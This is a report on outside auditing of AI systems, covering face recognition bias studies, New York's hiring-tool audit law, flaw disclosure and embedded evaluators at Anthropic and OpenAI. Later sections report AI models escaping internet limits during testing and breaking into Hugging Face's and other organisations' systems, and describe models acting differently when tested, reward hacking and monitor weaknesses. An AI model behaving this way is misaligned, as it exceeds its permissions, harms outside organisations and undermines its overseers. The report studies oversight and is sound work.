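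He also objected that the researchers had used an old version and had not stated their confidence threshold. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon advised police to ignore matches that scored below 99 per cent. Thresholds can change results greatly. IBM, for instance, counted only answers with a confidence above 99 per cent in its own imitation of the test, and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. The rate was 17.0 per cent in the retest, which counted every answer.

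Finally, Wood said Amazon had tested gender classification on more than 12,000 images of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. The company had also compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99 per cent threshold.

Buolamwini answered Amazon point by point, as reported in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use gender classification to narrow a search. She also said that some customers keep using old versions, that a high confidence score can accompany a wrong answer, and that many users never change the default settings. She added that Amazon had not given the demographic breakdown of its test images, so nobody else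 could assess its result. An Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition supported her point about thresholds when it told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", though it later said that it treated matches only as leads.

Researchers published an open letter that defended the study and urged Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. According to Biometric Update, the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division.

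Wood was right that an error rate for gender classification doesn't measure how often a system matches a suspect to the wrong person. But his rebuttal relied on an internal test that outsiders couldn't repeat and on a threshold that at least one police customer ignored.

### Government testing and the moratoria

Later in 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, published a study of 189 face recognition algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. African American women often had the highest rate of false matches.

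This weakened Wood's main objection for the industry in general, because the disparity appeared in recognition as well as in analysis. But it didn't settle the matter for Rekognition. Wood had written that NIST could not test Rekognition in the usual way, because nobody could download it and run it outside Amazon's servers.

Buolamwini wanted more than better accuracy. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a congressional committee that governments and companies could abuse even an accurate system. She asked for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition until rules were in place. San Francisco had already banned its city government from using it.

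In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial injustice, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a national law regulated it. The companies decided how long to stop and on what terms. The timing suggests that the protests mattered more than any test, since Amazon had known its test results for almost a year and a half. But the research had given campaigners evidence, and shareholders, civil rights groups and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had all cited Gender Shades in letters about the technology.

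### The limits of testing from outside

Buolamwini and Gebru could test only systems open to the public, which excluded Google because it offered no public gender classifier in 2017. Outsiders have even less access to systems that police already use. Buolamwini told Congress that American police departments did not report how well their systems performed in practice, whereas South Wales Police in Britain had reported a false-positive rate of 91 per cent. With only black-box access, the researchers also could not say why the classifiers failed, which is one argument for giving evaluators deeper access.

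Buolamwini warned that tests for bias could arguably break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, a risk the Gender Shades researchers reduced by using each service as an ordinary software developer would. She also warned that some vendors had reacted to criticism by making their products harder to test. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws.

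A company may also fix only what the test measures. The Gender Shades portraits show people facing the camera in good light, and the paper gives enough detail for a developer to rebuild the set and tune a product to it. That product could make few errors on the portraits and still make many on security footage.

Even a sincere attempt to fix bias can cause harm. After the first study, IBM built a database of a million faces to better represent human diversity, and Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that IBM's dealings with the researchers informed the project. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people who posted them had never agreed to this use. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) later cautioned that well-meant audits of this kind can harm the people they are supposed to protect.

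Nothing obliges a company to respond. When reporters asked about the findings in 2019, Microsoft declined to comment and Megvii did not immediately reply, according to Insurance Journal. Amazon rejected the findings and kept selling to police. In Bovens's terms, the researchers could pass judgment but could not compel an answer or impose a penalty. Any penalty had to come from customers, investors or legislators who had read about the results. A law can require organizations to commission audits, as New York City's does for hiring tools.

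### Flaw reports and safe harbours

Outside testers now also examine general-purpose models, including the ones behind chatbots, which can fail in many more ways than a gender classifier. Shayne Longpre and Ruth Appel's article summarises *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 authors about how to report such failures. Many researchers who find a flaw tell nobody, and others tell only one developer, although the same flaw often exists in rival models. For example, a prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may well work on another's.

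The paper borrows from computer security, where someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually warns its maker and allows time to fix it before going public. Buolamwini and Gebru had improvised something similar by giving seven weeks' notice. The 34 authors want a standard form for reporting AI flaws. It would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and state which of the developer's policies it violates. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the form should also record how often the bad output appears.

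They ask developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's published testing rules. This would remove much of researchers' fear of legal action, but developers would still write the rules. The other requests are that developers accept anonymous reports and pay rewards for reports of a wider range of flaws. In March 2025, many developers offered only an email address for reports, and those with reward schemes often limited them to security holes, which would have excluded the Gender Shades findings.

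The last proposal is a central Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected, including companies that build products on someone else's model. It could also help decide when to publish a flaw, since publishing before developers have fixed it can help people exploit it. None of these measures would let researchers test a system that is closed to the public or force developers to fix anything.

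Some evaluators have since adopted rules of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to publish a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities and to follow it. For example, Transluce, an organisation that studies how AI models behave, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. As is common in computer security, the policy provides for warning the developer before disclosing serious security flaws. Most of the problems Transluce finds fall into a separate category, behavioural flaws, which includes problems with a model's reliability and its effect on users' wellbeing. The policy also aims to protect Transluce's freedom to publish. It binds Transluce but not the developer.

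State legislators in the United States have concentrated on developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the security research project Disclose.io, examined ten state bills on advanced AI in August 2026 and found that none had a safe harbour for people who use AI to look for security holes. A Michigan bill, for instance, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model", and Disclose.io worries about what such wording means for researchers who use the same models to find and report holes. For people who test the AI models themselves, rather than use them as tools, the safe harbour that Longpre and Appel describe is a voluntary promise by each developer.

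## Audits required by law: New York City's rule on hiring tools

Buolamwini and Gebru could test a company's software, but they could not make a company submit to a test or publish the result. New York City has tried to do both by law. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

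### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are being considered for promotion. It covers early screening as well as the final choice, but not searches of a CV bank for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied yet. The law applies only if the job is tied to an office in the city or the employment agency is located there.

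To be covered by the law, the software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is exempt, so one company may need an audit for a product that another can use without one.

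To count as independent, an auditor must have had no part in making, selling or using the tool, and must not work for, or have a financial stake in, the employer or the tool's vendor. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor. The agency does not approve auditors, according to its guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, ten business days in advance, that it uses such a tool and which qualifications or traits the tool assesses. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

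Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, and that it gives applicants no right to sue. A bad audit result has no consequence under this law, and according to the agency's guide, employers need not take "any specific actions based on the results", although other laws against discrimination still apply.

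### The impact ratio

The central number in every audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software sends 40 of the men and 30 of the women to an interview. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor also calculates the ratio for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

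Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used the same figure to decide which gaps in its benefits model were "notable". Local Law 144 borrows the ratio from American regulators but sets no minimum.

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares. In one of the agency's worked examples, a tool scores people for "culture fit", and 75 per cent of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25 per cent of Asian women do, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. Under this law, the employer could publish those results and keep using the tool. The ratio can also change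 a lot when a group is small. The example includes only 12 Asian women, and their ratio would have doubled if three more of them had scored above the median.

The median may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. If men and women were equally likely to score above the median, the audit would report a ratio of 1, even if the company interviewed only the top 5 per cent of applicants and all of them were men.

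The ratio also doesn't measure validity, which is whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Software that chose at random from a large pool would produce ratios close to 1 and be useless for hiring. The audit required by Local Law 144 also doesn't test for bias by age or disability. Wright and colleagues note that the first American case of algorithmic hiring bias, settled with the federal regulator in 2023, concerned a system that automatically screened out older applicants.

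### Few audits, and no proof of a breach

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites and online profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that had jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

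Those figures don't prove mass disobedience, because an employer without a public audit may not have broken the law. It may not use hiring software, or it may give the software's score too little weight to fall under the law. It may also have broken the law by skipping the audit or keeping the result private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied, but couldn't determine how many were required to.

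When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. An outsider can't check that answer, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight recruiters give to a score. The study was limited because its sample was largely employers that hire Cornell graduates, and because the students didn't apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

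Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, because a ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Such a lawsuit might cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits they found were below 0.8. They knew of one employer that had taken down a report containing low ratios, though they could not establish why.

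### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered a larger set of 116 audits, all they could find up to November 2024, and 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. That doesn't contradict the earlier count, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. More seriously, they found that many of the ratios, high or low, were unreliable.

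In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 0.30, and their ratio would fall to 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues ran this kind of worst-case calculation on the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, 28 per cent of the ratios were below 0.8.

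Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The rules allow invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and the agency has set no requirements for it. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. The rules also let employers pool their records with other companies that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

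### The auditors' view

In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the new law, most of whom worked in auditing or advised employers. Most interviewees liked the law's aims but thought it was a poor way to run audits. Those who knew how the law came about said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool. In public comments, campaign groups asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to exempt themselves. The city kept the test, as industry had requested.

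Access to data was one of the auditors' biggest problems. The law places duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and doesn't have to share them. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor", and that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows of data "that would give stellar results". Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Auditors also reported guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city's rules forbid.

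The auditors interviewed by Wright and colleagues disagreed about what an auditor is. Some thought that advising a client would compromise their independence, while others sold advice alongside the audit, and two said that advisory work paid better. Another department of the employer did some early audits, on the theory that it was independent enough. Several interviewees said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some of the auditors' testimony is self-interested, since stricter rules would bring them more work, but these accounts support the suspicion that the public record leaves out bad results.

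### The state reviews the city

The law depends heavily on complaints, and job seekers rarely know enough to make one. A spokesperson told Columbia News Service that the city had received no complaints by September 2024 (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main figures. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the right agency. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the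 same companies. The agency made its decisions without using its workbook for such reviews or consulting the city's technology office, though both were available.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI, sells audits under the law, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's. They also explain that the 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. So the agency checked companies that had made some effort to comply, not the much larger number that had published nothing.

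The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Given the uncertainty that Wright and colleagues describe, a lack of evidence would be likely whether or not employers were complying. The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software where appropriate. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

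The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who took over early in 2026. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement under Levine across the agency's work, with more money and staff. In the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city council also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

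### Audit-washing

A weak audit can be worse than none if people believe it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for audits that falsely assure people that a company is meeting its obligations. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", in which a company takes credit for cosmetic environmental measures. One of the paper's examples is a privacy assessment that Google had to obtain under a settlement with the federal government. The assessment appeared to show perfect compliance, although court rulings in the same period suggested that Google had broken wiretapping laws. Such an assessment compares a company with its own goals, so a company can pass it and still break the law.

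Several New York audits could mislead readers. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it had left out the vast majority of the people they assessed because it lacked their demographic data. A job applicant who saw "passed" would have no reason to suspect this. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

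An honest, critical audit can also achieve little. Facebook commissioned a review of its civil rights record, and the final report in July 2020 sharply criticised its handling of hate speech and of posts by President Trump. The company promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them, and nobody could force it to adopt any. The German Marshall Fund counts this as a limit of voluntary auditing, even though the auditors showed independence. Local Law 144 requires an audit, but it also leaves the employer free to ignore the result.

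### What other industries learned about auditors

Many of these problems were known before New York wrote its rules. In a 2022 survey of audits in other industries, Raji and colleagues collected evidence on how an auditor's position affects what the auditor finds.

Some of the strongest evidence on what biases auditors concerns who pays them. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. Car owners who can choose their own emissions inspector tend to avoid stations that fail cars, which rewards leniency. Selling other services to the audited firm creates a similar temptation. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees as well as audit fees from Enron, an energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. A law passed after Enron's collapse restricts such sales by financial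 auditors. New York has no equivalent restriction, and several of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed also sold advice.

Auditors also seem to judge companies less strictly once they know them. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before. It is less clear how to fix this, because an auditor who returns each year also learns how the company works, and studies of compulsory auditor rotation have had mixed results.

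Formal access to a company's records is not always enough to reveal problems. A study of PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory inspections found that they missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. Unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care than announced ones. Hiring audits have no obvious equivalent of a surprise visit, but requiring auditors to choose the sample of records themselves would address the New York auditor's concern about hand-picked rows.

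New York differs most clearly from practice elsewhere on accreditation. The schemes in the survey that let the audited company choose and pay its own auditor all required the auditor to be accredited. New York lets employers choose and pay their auditors but accredits none of them. Raji and colleagues suggest an oversight board that could set standards and discipline auditors who break them, like the one Congress created for financial auditors in 2002. They prefer that a regulator or accrediting body select the auditor, or that a central fund pay.

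Their survey is also relevant to the city's reliance on its helpline. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections, but residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to use a 311 line to report problems in their streets. If the same is true of hiring, some of the people the law should protect will be the least likely to complain.

### Newer rules for frontier AI developers

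Later rules apply to the companies that build the most capable AI models, some of which have also made voluntary commitments to outside auditors under a White House accord. Illinois's SB 315 provides for an annual independent audit of these developers. Placing the duty on the developer avoids a problem with New York's rule, under which auditors must get data from vendors who have no obligation to help. It also closes New York's main loophole, because a developer can't exempt itself by saying that its customers give the model's output little weight.

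New York's auditors counted as independent under the city's definition even though employers chose and paid them, so "independent" means less than it seems to. Tests of a model also go out of date quickly, so a yearly audit is better suited to checking whether a developer followed its own safety plan than to testing the model itself.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most advanced models for the gravest risks, in addition to the companies' own tests. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and it set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them with fines.

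The code fixes more of the problems with New York's rule than a simple audit requirement would. It requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and developers to give them adequate access, time and resources. Developers must also send a regulator a report on each model, so oversight doesn't depend on someone finding the right web page. Signatories commit not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, so a bad result can block a release.

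But the developer still chooses and pays the evaluators, and it sets the criteria for acceptable risk. It can also go without outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer first decides for itself whether either exception applies, much as New York employers decide whether they need an audit, although here a regulator can ask for the reasons. The public may see only a summary of the report.

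## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most outside tests of advanced AI models rely on black-box access, as Gender Shades did. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of outsiders work inside their companies, with access to some internal systems, documents and staff. Banks and nuclear plants have long had inspectors on site. Unlike bank inspectors, who are there by law, these evaluators are invited by the developer and negotiate with it over what they may see and publish.

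### Why a test of the finished model is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, made an early and influential case for deeper access. It argued that an auditor who can only query a model will miss failures that an auditor with access to its weights could find. With the weights, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that cause bad behaviour, study the calculations behind an answer, and retrain the model to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show. The paper also called for auditors to see the training data and the developer's code and internal test results.

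Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models work against their developers, has since made the case for examining the company as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why a test just before release is insufficient:

- A model can do damage before its release. Developers use their newest models internally to write code and run experiments, and a model with harmful aims could, for instance, tamper with its successor.
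- Much of the risk depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.
- Models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may then behave better than usual.

Evaluators inside the company can partly get around the last problem by reading records of the model's ordinary work, where it had less reason to suspect a test.

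*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, makes a further argument that should appeal to developers. Remote evaluators need login credentials, which thieves can steal. On site, the developer can supply the computers, log what evaluators open and check what they take away. Theft is a realistic worry. In August 2026 METR, the non-profit that has done most of the embedded work so far, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key was only for public models.

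### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI later said it had "temporarily slowed model development" as a result. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. In August a similar case at Meta became public.

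All these failures occurred while the developers were testing their own models. Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. To catch it, an outsider would have needed to examine how OpenAI ran its tests. An embedded evaluator might not have prevented the break-in, but no other kind of outside evaluator could have tried.

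OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate what its models had done. Staff from both groups worked at OpenAI for six days. They could ask how the company had assembled the data it gave them, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved limited. But they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

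### METR's reviews and the first onsite tests

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) already had a working relationship with Anthropic. It reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has access to material that the public doesn't see. One of the earliest of these reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts.

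The next review, in March 2026, covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. The reviewers had seen much more than the public had. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic had supplied for METR's previous review: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

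METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And it had overlooked the possibility that AI could add to the danger by speeding up research substantially before automating it completely.

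METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. If METR had reported only a pass, readers would not have learned that Anthropic's argument was weak.

The review also had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published one review of the original and another that accounted for the expected changes. METR told readers to rely on the review of the original, so Anthropic could not erase the criticism by fixing the text. Anthropic's August report did address how much AI was speeding up its research, though the timing alone doesn't prove that METR's criticism was the reason.

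For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The access included the models' raw "chains of thought", the working notes that a model writes before it answers.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks on a similar test at OpenAI. Both tests found previously unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

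### The September pledges and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic's first named partner was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. It also acknowledges that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

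In the same month, AI companies and the American government agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one of them as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters later reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors under the accord by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

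### What the contracts allow

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but the company can require narrow redactions.

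Anthropic likens the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their daily access is comparable, but American bank examiners have theirs by law, while METR has only an agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its own pilots a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors and agreed a separate subject with each:

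- Apollo Research is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. A further test of monitoring is planned.
- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.
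- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the role looks much like contract work.

The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots. The details for Transluce come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and those for Apollo come mostly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's article.

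| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Systems | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
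| Staff | About 15 interviews for its autumn assessment | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | No right to interviews among the published terms |
| Payment | None for the autumn assessment, but free use of Anthropic's models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions, no veto | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

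OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who will work there, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI can ask all four assessors to delay publication. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce raises the issue first with its contact at the company and then with executives. It can also appeal to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

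Transluce says that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It can ask for more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce's contract also forbids it to publish results about internal-only models. Embedded assessment is supposed to cover models that nobody outside the company can test, but in this case the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so somebody besides management will see them. In Bovens's terms, the committee, but not the public, could act as a forum for the internal-only models.

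Apollo has a different restriction and can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having office rumours published, but it may also keep a worried employee's true account private. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

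### What METR found at Anthropic

The most substantial public result of this access so far concerns the use of AI to build better AI. Many researchers fear that if models take over most of this work, progress could become too fast for people to control. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure how far this had gone at one company.

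The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In addition to interviews, they had internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

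METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

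When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which is much less alarming. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but described this estimate as substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought that other causes had probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

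On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's own statements on the matter. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had described a significant speed-up from AI that was less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

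The public wording gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own analysis supported, though it was not false. Only someone who had seen both versions could have discovered this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

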